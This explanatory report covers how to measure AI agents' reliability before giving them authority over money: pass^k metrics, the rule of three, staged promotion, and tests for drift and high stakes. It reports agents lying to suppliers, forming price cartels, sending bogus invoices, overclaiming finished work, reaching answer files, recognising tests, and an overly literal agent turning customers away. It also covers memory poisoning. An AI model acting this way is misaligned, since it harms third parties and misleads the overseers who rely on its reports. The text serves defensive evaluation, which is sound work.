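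The mortgage rule doesn't legally apply to such an account, and it doesn't require a cushion even for mortgages. A yearly review is also too infrequent for an agent, so the principal might check the balance every month and take back any surplus. The rule's method of estimating bills is more useful. If the servicer doesn't know the next charge, it may use last year's, raised by no more than consumer price inflation. A principal can set the monthly transfer the same way instead of relying on the agent's forecast, which a hijacked agent could inflate to get more money into its account.

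## Measuring reliability before granting authority

A cap or a small reserve limits the damage an agent's mistakes can do, but a principal also needs to know how often the agent is likely to make them. Developers usually report an average success rate on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. An average suits per-interaction trust fairly well, because a user who gets a bad answer can often reject it and ask again. An agent with standing authority may act on a bad answer before anyone can reject it. It also repeats the same kinds of task for months, so the principal needs to know whether it gets them right every time.

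### One attempt and every attempt

Pass@1 is the probability that an agent completes a task on a single attempt, averaged over the tasks in the test. Pass^k is the probability that it completes the same task on all k attempts. If an agent processes a refund correctly seven times and gets it wrong the eighth time, that refund counts as a failure under pass^8.

A third measure, pass@k, counts a task as passed if at least one of k attempts succeeds. This is useful for a programmer who can generate eight versions of some code and keep the best, but not for actions such as payments, where an agent can't make several attempts and keep only the best one.

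The best-known early result comes from τ-bench, a 2024 test in which agents handle customer-service requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 61 per cent of retail tasks on a single attempt but only 25 per cent on all eight attempts (cited in Khanal, Tao and Zhou, *Beyond pass@1*, 2026). If every attempt had an independent 61 per cent chance of success, only about 2 per cent of tasks (0.61⁸) would have passed all eight times. The real figure was much higher because the failures clustered by task. For example, an agent that always succeeded on a quarter of the tasks, and succeeded 48 per cent of the time on the rest, would produce almost exactly these results.

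Clustering helps a principal who can find out which tasks the agent handles reliably and delegate only those. The average doesn't identify them.

### Results for newer models

The best models now perform far better than GPT-4o, but they still don't reliably repeat their successes. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, 20 times each. Ordinary code checked the company's records, and an attempt failed if the agent had made a wrong change, missed a necessary one or added an extra one. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5 per cent of single attempts, but on only 47.5 per cent of tasks did it succeed all 20 times. Kimi-K3 fell from 57.4 to 17.6 per cent. A buyer who compared only averages would see a nine-point gap between these models and miss the 30-point gap in repeated success.

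The ranking of two agents can even reverse when they must succeed on every attempt rather than at least one. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave agents difficult programming tasks five times each. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6 Astra earned full marks all five times on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Someone who can check several attempts and choose one would prefer Claude Opus 5.5's results, while someone who gets only one attempt might prefer GPT-6 Astra's.

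A model's average score can also look stable while its results on individual tasks change. When *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 benchmark tasks, results varied on 18 per cent of tasks for the most consistent model and 46 per cent for the least consistent. Gains on some tasks cancelled losses on others, so the models' averages barely changed.

A principal also needs to know how the agent fails. Li and colleagues sorted failed attempts by their main fault. For Claude Opus 5, 96.4 per cent of failures involved trouble with tools, such as not recovering from an error, and 2 per cent involved a wrong change to the records. Since it failed about a third of its attempts, a wrong change was the main fault in roughly one attempt in 150. For the older o3-pro, it was the main fault in more than one attempt in five. The true rates could be higher, because the tool category includes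 attempts in which the agent carried on as if a failed step had worked. Many failed attempts ended normally, so a principal who read only the agent's final message could miss them.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Repeated success is only part of reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) define four dimensions of reliability, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields, and measure them with twelve metrics. They released the paper in February 2026 and later added newer models.

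| Dimension | What the metrics cover | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action in the same order, and cost about the same | Agents often fail tasks that they can solve |
| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds after tool faults, changes in data format or rewording of its instructions | Most agents cope with faults, but some fail after a rewording |
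| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates successes from failures, plus a combined score | Confidence is more accurate overall, but agents have not consistently become better at spotting their own failures |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm results | Newer models break fewer rules, and wrong charges and refunds are the most common violation |

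Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 research and reasoning tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, and ran each task five times. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

Princeton researchers conclude that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. Their *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows accuracy ranging from 16.7 to 80 per cent across 15 agents, but overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. On airline tasks, the *taubench airline* page gives GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 79.5 per cent and a reliability of 0.89, up from 60.3 per cent and 0.81 for the earlier GPT-5.2. The share of tasks completed without breaking a rule, as assessed by an AI judge, fell slightly between the two models,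 from 94.9 to 93.6 per cent.

The overall score needs careful reading because its measure of outcome consistency rewards consistent failure as much as consistent success. The measure is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, as does one that fails all five times, while one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. The least accurate agent on the tracker scores 0.80. The scoring may also explain part of the slow improvement, since robustness makes up a third of the overall score and most models were already near the maximum for robustness.

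Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average could hide the fact that an agent behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 per cent. They treat safety as a separate requirement, and a principal should too. A principal should also look at the individual metrics. For example, an agent that can tell which payments it is likely to get wrong can refer them to a person. GPT-5.5 scored 0.72 for this ability on the airline tasks, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

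### Longer tasks

Khanal and colleagues studied how reliability changes with the length of a task. They gave ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing. Each model tried each task three times in each of two setups, for a total of 23,392 runs. The table shows the average success rate on a single attempt with the standard setup.

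| Estimated time for a person | Average pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% |
| 2 hours or more | 52.1% |

The decline varied widely by type of work. On a score that gives partial credit, programming scores fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document processing scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Performance on short tasks also did not reliably predict performance on long ones. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on the shortest tasks, at 94.9 per cent, but came fourth on the longest, at 66.7 per cent.

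In the other setup, agents had a notebook for recording observations. The notebook made six of the ten models perform worse on the longer tasks and had little effect on the rest. Long-running agents usually depend on some kind of memory, so a principal should test an agent with the same memory it will use at work.

The ten models are no longer among the strongest, but *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) found a similar decline in newer models that operate a computer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24 per cent of tasks shorter than 45 minutes. No model shown completed more than 10 per cent of tasks that took about two and a half hours.

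Researchers disagree about how errors build up within a task. If each step succeeds independently with probability r, a task of H steps succeeds with probability r^H. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) found that this formula fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, though the tasks were artificial and most of the models were older. Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster than the formula predicts, because an agent that goes wrong tends to stay wrong. Their results support this for some weaker models. The formula predicted that Qwen3 30B would complete 33 per cent of the tasks lasting 30 minutes to two hours, but it completed 22.2 per cent. DeepSeek V3, however, completed 84.8 per cent, more than the predicted 74 per cent.

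*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked subtasks. Excluding chains that no model completed, success fell from 93 per cent on single subtasks to 74 per cent on chains of 20. Agents did 33 percentage points better on the longest chains than the formula predicts, perhaps partly because efficient agents didn't need to repeat every subtask. A principal therefore can't calculate success on a long job from success on its parts, and has to test the whole job.

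An agent that pays bills for six months mostly does many short tasks, not one six-month task, so the tasks used to test it should be as long as the real ones. If a task is long, the principal can split it and have a person or program check the result of each part.

### The expected loss in a month

Even a very low failure rate matters if the agent acts often enough. Suppose an agent succeeds on 99.9 per cent of its actions and takes 1,500 actions a month. If the actions are independent, the chance of at least one failure in a month is

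1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 78%.

On average there will be 1.5 failures a month. If each one costs $200, then

expected loss = actions × failure rate × loss per failure = 1,500 × 0.001 × $200 = $300 a month.

The principal can compare this figure with the value of the agent's work. A $300 loss may be acceptable if the agent saves 20 hours of bookkeeping. But some months will be worse than average, and about one in 15 will have four or more failures, costing at least $800.

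If failures are not independent, the expected loss is the same, but the losses can be rarer and larger. Suppose failures come 15 at a time because one wrong account number makes every payment to a supplier fail. The loss is then $3,000 about once every ten months, which still averages $300 a month. A principal who watched this agent for three months would have nearly a three in four chance of seeing no failures.

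Rare, severe failures can also cost more than all the ordinary ones. If an agent takes 1,500 actions a month and one in 100,000 causes a $50,000 loss, these failures add 1,500 × 0.00001 × $50,000 = $750 to the expected monthly loss. Capping the loss from any one action at $1,000 would reduce this to $15.

### The rule of three

If an agent completes n independent trials without failing, its principal can take 3/n as an approximate 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate. This "rule of three" works because an agent with a true failure rate of p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of completing all n trials without failing, and that chance is 5 per cent when p is about 3/n.

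| Independent trials with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | Average failures in 1,500 actions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 14% | about 210 |
| 300 | 1% | 15 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.5 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.15 |

The rule gives a figure that is slightly too high for very small tests, so the first row uses the exact formula. That row applies to each task that Claude Opus 5 succeeded at in all 20 attempts. On their own, those 20 successes can't rule out a failure rate of one in eight.

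Supporting a claim that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 actions takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. At 1,500 actions a month, collecting them would take 20 months, and the operator would probably replace the model in that time. If one trial fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, so the principal would need about 47,000 trials to support the same claim.

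The 99 per cent figure is a lower bound, so an agent with 300 clean trials may be much more reliable than that, but a principal can't establish this with a few hundred tests. Testing can expose a poor agent fairly quickly, but to guard against rare, serious failures, the principal has to rely mainly on limiting the agent's authority.

### Repeated tests and real work

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but testers often run the same cases repeatedly. Suppose a business runs 300 old invoices through an agent 100 times each. This gives 30,000 runs, but an agent that can read a particular invoice once can probably read it again. A standard approximation is

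effective trials = mk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of cases, k is the number of runs per case and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same case. If ρ is 0.5, the 30,000 runs are worth only about 594 independent trials. If there are no failures, the test gives the business no way to estimate ρ, so the cautious choice is to count only the 300 different invoices.

Wan and colleagues ran each model 55 times on the longest chains, but those runs came from only 11 simulated company systems, with five runs in each. Treating all 55 as independent would have made the margin of error look about half its real size.

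Different test cases can share a weakness. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested 13 agents on analytical tasks, running each task three times. In one category, 11 of the agents had no task that they got right all three times. A test without that category would have missed this problem.

Real work is also messier than most tests. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared ordinary tasks with versions of the same tasks with added hazards. The five models that did best on the ordinary tasks scored 92.9 per cent on those and 46.3 per cent on the harder versions. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on the ordinary tasks but first on the harder ones. Repeating the ordinary tests would not have revealed this drop, because the models often failed the harder version on every attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 93 per cent of the ordinary tasks on one attempt, but only 44 per cent of the harder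 ones even when the best of four attempts counted.

Agents may also find the answers to a test. The Princeton researchers found that agents in their GAIA setup could reach a file containing the correct answers, and that some had looked up published copies online. They blocked access to both before releasing their final results. A business can reduce this risk by testing with its own unpublished records, after removing any sign of how staff handled each case.

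### Extending authority in stages

Since no test fully resembles the job, a principal can extend authority gradually and collect evidence along the way. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation set minimum standards for consistency and safety before an agent leaves a pilot, and raise them as the agent gains autonomy. They don't propose specific thresholds.

The procedure below is for a business that makes 60 supplier payments a month. The numbers are judgments about what such a business could reasonably collect, not an industry standard. It divides failures into three levels:

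- A minor failure causes no loss, such as putting a payment in the wrong expense category.
- A moderate failure causes a small loss that the business can recover or absorb, such as a late fee.
- A severe failure sends money to the wrong party, exceeds the agent's authority, destroys something irreplaceable or involves a false report of what the agent did.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to move on | Failures that block promotion |
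|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Observe | Read records and log what it would do | 600 different past invoices, plus planted duplicates, forged bank details and hidden instructions | Any severe failure, or more than 12 moderate ones |
| 2. Propose | Draft payments that staff enter themselves | 120 proposals, compared with decisions staff made beforehand | Any severe failure, or more than two moderate ones |
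| 3. Act with approval | Send each payment after a person approves it | 120 payments, plus tests with lost connections and refused approvals | Any severe failure, any payment that differs from the approved one, or any duplicate |
| 4. Act within a small cap | Pay known suppliers alone, up to an amount the business can afford to lose | 180 payments, all checked against the bank's records | Any severe failure, or more than one moderate one |
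| 5. Extend | Use one higher limit or make one new kind of payment at a time | New cases that cover the added authority, starting at an earlier stage | Any severe failure, which also returns the agent to an earlier stage |

A near miss counts as severely as the failure it would have caused. If the agent proposes a payment to a forged account and a bookkeeper stops it, the proposal counts as a severe failure, because the bookkeeper will not be there to stop such payments at stage 4. After any severe failure, the business should find the cause, fix it and restart the count, since the repaired agent may behave differently.

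Each stage can reveal problems that the earlier ones couldn't. Past invoices test the agent's judgment, but they don't show what it does when a payment system returns an error, which is when most of the failures in Li and colleagues' study occurred. At stage 2, staff should decide before they see the agent's proposal, or they may just agree with it. At stage 3, the business can plant a few bad payments to check that the person approving them is paying attention, and have the bank block those payments in case she approves them.

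No single stage provides strong evidence. An agent that makes a severe error once in 200 payments has a 55 per cent chance of getting through the 120 proposals without one. If the trials are independent, its chance of getting through all 1,020 trials in the first four stages without one is less than 1 per cent. If an agent does get through, the upper bound on its rate of severe errors is about 0.3 per cent.

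At 60 payments a month and a $200 cap on each, that bound corresponds to an expected loss of about $35 a month. A company whose agent takes 1,500 actions a month would face about $880 with the same record, so it would need more trials or a lower cap. Neither figure applies once the business raises the cap, because a clean record with small payments may not carry over to large ones.

Stages 2 to 4 would take the small business about seven months, but it doesn't have to complete them all. If approving 60 payments takes an hour a month, the business may reasonably leave the agent at stage 3.

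## Testing for changes over time and at higher stakes

A business that has watched its agent make a thousand small payments knows how the agent handles small payments now, but much less about how it will behave after its notes have grown for six months or when a $50,000 invoice arrives. Tests can cover both situations, but only if someone designs them for that purpose.

### Four causes of change

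Suppose an agent has paid a printing firm correctly for three months and then sends a payment to the wrong account. The agent may have lost its note of the firm's new bank details or remembered them wrongly. It may have begun to treat clearing the list of unpaid invoices as its goal and stopped checking whom it was paying. Someone may have planted false details in its memory. Or the payment may have been unusually large, and the agent may handle large payments differently.

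These failures cause the same loss but need different remedies. Better record-keeping helps an agent that forgets, but it also preserves any false details an outsider has planted. Repeating the instructions may correct an agent that has drifted from its goal, but not one that has the wrong account number. A test with small payments will miss a problem that occurs only with large ones, however long the test runs.

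### Lost and mistaken memory

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. An agent that works for months produces far more text than fits in that window, so it has to keep notes and consult them.

Luna, an agent that manages a San Francisco shop called Andon Market, wrote an attendance policy for its staff and then lost track of it. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that one worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. For months, Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training but took no further action. Andon Labs, the start-up that set up the shop, then told Luna to search its memory for its own rules. Luna recommended dismissal, which people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out. The policy had been in Luna's memory the whole time, so storing a rule is not enough if nothing prompts the agent to look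 for it.

An agent can also fill a gap with false information. In Project Vend, a 2025 experiment, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, for a time told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. It also claimed to recall a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah, and for about a day it insisted that it was a human who could deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic never worked out what triggered this.

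That model is now old, as are those in Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), the first long simulation of this kind. All of those models had runs that went badly off course. The failures had no clear link to when the context window filled up, which suggests that limited space was not the only cause.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and had a proper system for tracking customers and orders. One of the most effective changes was making it follow a procedure of checking prices and delivery times before it answered a request. It then quoted higher prices and later delivery dates, but both were more realistic. A principal can do the same by having ordinary software show the agent the relevant rule before each payment.

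### Drift from the assigned goal

Researchers call a gradual departure from the assigned goal "goal drift". *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines it as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal. For example, an agent that checks other agents' work may become so intent on accepting only answers beyond doubt that it rejects good ones. An agent that checks invoices could delay correct payments in the same way.

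*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested for goal drift in a simulation where agents traded stocks for a fictional hedge fund and had to maximise its profits. Recent models kept to that goal well, even under pressure to abandon it. But when the same models received the working history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued in the wrong direction. A model's general tendency to put higher-ranking instructions first poorly predicted whether it would resist.

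Upgrading an agent's model may create similar conditions, because the new model inherits the old one's history. The amount it inherits may matter. In Vaid's programming experiments, the habit of cheating largely disappeared when a new agent received only its predecessor's notes. Passing on a short, checked list of facts therefore looks safer than passing on the full record, although the two studies used different tasks and different kinds of bad behaviour.

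Project Vend had milder cases. After an employee questioned its discounts, Claudius announced it would end them, but was offering them again within days. In the second phase, Anthropic added a manager agent called Seymour Cash to impose discipline. Staff sometimes found in the morning that the two agents had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Firmer instructions eventually solved that problem. The messages wasted little more than computing time, but two agents with a payment card could also have spent money all night.

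### Information planted by others

An agent with a lasting memory can act in March on something false that it read in January. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) studied agents built on OpenClaw, a system for running agents continuously in the background. Some of the false content the agents came across during background activity entered their lasting memory and influenced what they did later, without their having to obey a malicious instruction. Surrounding the false content with a lot of other material greatly reduced the effect but did not remove it.

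The problem came from two ordinary design choices, running background activity in the same session as the user's own work and having the agents save memories routinely. A principal can ask the operator to separate background activity from the user's work and to record the source of every saved fact. An agent should not be able to use a supplier's bank details if their only source is something it read while browsing.

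People can also mislead an agent directly. In Project Vend's second phase, a staff member told Claudius, without evidence, that everyone in their part of the company had voted for a name for the manager. Claudius accepted this and, after more confusion, announced that an employee named Mihir had become the chief executive. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that in another trial, *Wall Street Journal* reporters talked a vending agent into giving away its entire stock.

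Shapira and colleagues' *Agents of Chaos* (2026) tested agents that had persistent memory, email accounts and control of their own computers. Twenty researchers interacted with them over two weeks, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers. The study describes eleven failures, in which agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed private information or took destructive actions. Some agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. In other cases, agents refused improper requests. One rejected every attempt by a stranger to turn it against other agents, and one would not forge the sender's address on an email, even after the tester called it a harmless exercise. These individual cases show what can go wrong with such agents, but they do not provide a failure rate that a principal could use.

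### A simulated year with a vending machine

Simulations let researchers watch an agent manage money over a long period without waiting that long themselves. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It can search the internet, email suppliers, move stock, and keep notes and reminders. It pays $2 a day for the site, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the agent's bank balance at the end.

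The newest results are in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, published on 24 September 2026. Each of the three models did six solo runs and also competed against the others in an "arena". The table includes two slightly older models for comparison.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods that it had not paid for |
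| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined a price cartel in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected price-fixing about thirty times, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

Results vary from run to run. The leaderboard lists a margin of ±$2,094 around Claude Opus 5's average, but only ±$373 around GPT-5.6 Terra's average of $7,343.

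Long runs alone no longer seem to make the best models fail. Andon Labs found that the leading models kept using their tools at a steady rate all year. Dishonesty is now the more typical failure. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the false price. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes. A lie in one email might not be repeated, but an agent will reread its notes, and so will any model that takes over from it.

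These lies benefited the agent's principal, at least in the simulation. In real life, a supplier who found out might stop delivering or sue, and price-fixing is a crime in many countries.

Differences between versions also matter to anyone who relies on an agent's past record. Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than Claude Opus 5 but avoided cartels, unlike its predecessor. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. When an operator switches models, one kind of conduct may improve while another worsens, so the principal needs to repeat the tests after every switch.

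### Shops and businesses with real money

Andon Labs and others have also given agents real businesses to run. The first two rows of the table are out of date because they cover models that are several generations old.

| Trial | Money and tools | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase (2025) | Web search, notes, messages to customers, control of prices | About a month | Net loss |
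| Project Vend, second phase (2025) | Also customer records, cost data and a browser, but people approved purchases | Months | Few loss-making weeks by the end |
| Andon Market, San Francisco (2026) | $100,000, a company card, email, a phone line and security cameras | Open since April | Some sales but no profit by August |
| Café in Stockholm (2026) | A lease and a budget | Open since spring | No profit by November |
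| Seven online businesses (2026) | $300 and a computer each | 72 hours | No revenue |
| Fifteen online businesses (2026) | $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, email and a browser each | 77 hours | Every business lost money |

The café shows how misleading a short trial can be. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) described its first two weeks. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) reports that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. The agent may not have become any worse, since early customers may have come for the novelty and not returned, but a judgment based on the first two weeks would still have been wrong.

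Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which each agent received $300 and an instruction to make as much money as possible. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked them. It then sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices immediately. A small balance limits how much of its principal's money an agent can lose, but not what the agent can try to take from other people or what they might later claim from the principal.

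In the latest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each ran five businesses, starting on 30 November 2026. All fifteen businesses lost money, between $18 and $503 each. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. It spent little on advertising and asked for human help 21 times. It also interpreted a 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it turned away customers it could have served. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but lost an average of $203, mostly through advertising. Gemini 4 Neon lost an average of $256 and twice entered a made-up birth date on a form.

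Someone choosing an agent to look after money might reasonably prefer the one that did almost nothing, but the same caution could make it leave a bill unpaid. The trial was short, and the losses exclude the cost of running the models. The trial still suggests that success in a simulated shop does not transfer easily, since GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor leads the vending-machine simulation.

### Trust built on small amounts

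None of these trials tested whether an agent behaves well with small sums and badly with large ones. Economists have studied that problem in people. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone deciding whether to trust another party, who may be a friend or an enemy and can show reliability only through actions. An enemy therefore has a reason to build a reputation by behaving like a friend, until it gains more by exploiting that reputation than by continuing.

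Suppose a dishonest bookkeeper expects her job to be worth $60,000 more to her, over her remaining years in it, than any other job she could get. If she is certain that her employer would catch her stealing and dismiss her, and she ignores any other punishment, she gains by stealing only when she can take more than $60,000. Ten years of accurate $500 payments would therefore not distinguish her from an honest bookkeeper. The threshold also falls as she approaches retirement, because she has less to lose by being dismissed.

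Sobel still leaves room for relying on reputation, which in his theory explains how long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts, since both sides have something to lose by ending them. An AI agent draws no salary and may not value its future employment as the bookkeeper does, but it could show the same pattern without planning to. If its developer trained it mainly on small, routine tasks, its good behaviour might not extend to different situations.

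### What a thousand clean transactions show

Suppose 99 per cent of systems behave well at any stakes and 1 per cent behave well only when the stakes are low. The 1 per cent is an assumption, since nobody knows the real share. A principal picks a system at random and sees it complete 1,000 small transactions without a fault. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is one of the bad ones is

P(bad | record) = 0.01 × P(record | bad) / [0.01 × P(record | bad) + 0.99 × P(record | good)].

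Both kinds behave well at low stakes, so the probability of a clean record, P(record), is 1 for each. The answer is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99), still 1 per cent. Another million small transactions would not change it. If both kinds also make occasional honest mistakes at the same rate, the two probabilities fall equally and the answer stays the same.

The clean record does help to rule out systems that are careless at any stakes. Suppose these make up a further 10 per cent of systems and get one transaction in 100 wrong, which leaves 89 per cent that are good. A careless system has only about a 0.004 per cent chance of completing 1,000 transactions without an error. But with the careless systems practically ruled out, the share that behaves badly only at high stakes rises slightly, from 1 to 1.1 per cent.

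Realistic tests at high stakes can lower the figure, but how much they lower it depends on whether the bad systems can tell they are being tested. The table uses the first example again, in which 1 per cent of systems are bad and the rest are good.

| Evidence | Probability that the system is bad |
|---|---|
| 1,000 clean transactions at low stakes | 1% |
| Five clean high-value tests, each with an independent 50% chance of exposing a bad system | 0.03% |
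| Five clean high-value tests, if half of the bad systems recognise every test and the rest fail at once | 0.5% |
| Five clean high-value tests, if bad systems recognise all of them | 1% |

In the third row, a sixth test would add no information, because the only bad systems left recognise every test. The principal would need a different kind of test, or a limit on what the agent can access.

### Mistakes and betrayal

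A reader could fairly object that agents' failures so far look little like the bookkeeper's plan. Luna forgot a policy, Claudius invented an account, and Lobstar Wilde apparently gave away its holdings after a crash erased its recent memory. Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. Many statements met that standard, but the agents were deceiving suppliers and rivals to earn more for the business. No agent in these trials is known to have built up a good record in order to rob its own principal.

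For the principal, however, a record at low stakes is weak evidence of how an agent will act at high stakes, whether the danger is a mistake or a betrayal. Suppose an agent misreads European invoices, in which a full stop separates thousands, and takes "€1.500" to mean one euro and fifty cents. It would make no errors on invoices below €1,000, because they contain no such separator. The fault would first appear on a larger payment, even after a thousand correct small ones. Large payments also tend to be rarer, so the agent has had less practice with them, and they tend to involve more documents and conditions and to attract more fraud.

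The cause matters when the principal tries to fix the problem. An agent that misreads a number will probably misread it in a test too, so a few large test invoices should expose the error. But an agent that behaves differently when it believes the money is real might pass those tests.

### Whether models recognise tests

Models can often distinguish tests from real use. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to sort records of conversations and tasks into the two categories. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Those models are now old, and newer ones may well do better.

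Recognising a test does not necessarily make a model behave well. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, an undated article, reports that models in Vending-Bench knew they were in a simulation and still chose to deceive. They may have seen it as a game in which nobody could get hurt, so a simulation could make an agent look worse, as well as better, than it would be at work. But according to the article, Andon Labs' co-founder doubts that models distinguish simulated from real situations reliably enough for the difference to restrain them, which makes it risky to dismiss bad conduct in a test as play.

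Small inconsistencies can reveal to an agent that it is being tested. In Project Vend's first phase, the experimenters told Claudius that it was using email when it was using Slack, and it noticed. A business is better placed to avoid such inconsistencies, because it can build tests from its own past invoices, run them in its own systems, and mix them with real work. It can also check the agent's written reasoning, where the operator makes that available, for remarks about being in a test. Finding none proves little, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

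### A test plan

The tests below are for a business whose agent already handles small payments. They take place in a copy of the business's systems.

| Test | What the business does | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Long run | Gives the agent at least as much work as it would do between two reviews, with simulated dates | More errors or skipped checks in the last tenth of the run than in the first |
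| Restart | Stops the agent just after a payment, before it saves a note, then starts it again | It pays twice or reports the wrong balance |
| New model | Replaces the model and passes on notes that contain a bad habit | The new model continues the habit |
| Conflicting instructions | Lets a supplier's request contradict the owner's written policy | The agent follows the supplier, or chooses without asking |
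| False information | Has a security specialist place a harmless false fact in material that the agent reads | The agent relies on it days later |
| Changed balance | Repeats the same tasks with $2,000, $200,000 and almost nothing in the account | The agent spends more freely or drops checks when the balance changes |
| High value | Presents pairs of invoices that differ only in size, such as $180 and $48,000 | The agent checks the larger one less carefully or handles it differently without a reason in the policy |

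The paired invoices test the effect of size most directly. If the agent handles the small invoice correctly and the large one badly, the amount is the likely cause, because everything else was the same. Some differences are appropriate, such as asking for approval of the $48,000 invoice if the policy requires it. The business should run each pair several times.

The test should not put any real assets at risk, including other people's. The copied bank should look and respond like the real one but move no money, and the agent's credential should work only there. Outgoing emails and invoices should go to test addresses, because an agent like Qwen 3.8 could otherwise bill strangers. The agent should also be unable to reach the live systems from the copy.

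Long runs are affordable for most businesses. Andon Labs puts the cost of a simulated year of Vending-Bench at $104 with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra, so six runs would cost between about $620 and $4,900. Realistic high-value cases are harder to produce because a small business may have only a few large invoices on record and would have to invent the rest.

If the agent handles 60 different high-value cases without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 5 per cent on its failure rate in such cases, provided the agent does not recognise them as tests. At that rate, a $48,000 payment would carry an expected loss of up to $2,400. Few owners would accept that to save a few minutes, so it makes sense for a person to keep approving the largest payments even after the agent has passed every test.

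## Checking the agent's records and assets

An agent that has passed every test still has to be monitored at work, because tests cover only a sample of cases and the agent goes on acting for months. Banks and investment firms check their own staff by comparing records kept by different parties and having outsiders inspect the assets without warning, rather than relying on what the staff say they did. Asking an agent what it did is the quickest check, but it provides only the agent's own account.

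### Why the agent's own report is not enough

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models file-review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service. They compared each agent's final report with a transcript of what it had opened. A file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. By that lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs. In 80.4 per cent of those incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the gap. The files fitted in every model's context window, and nobody had broken the tools or told the agents to hide anything.

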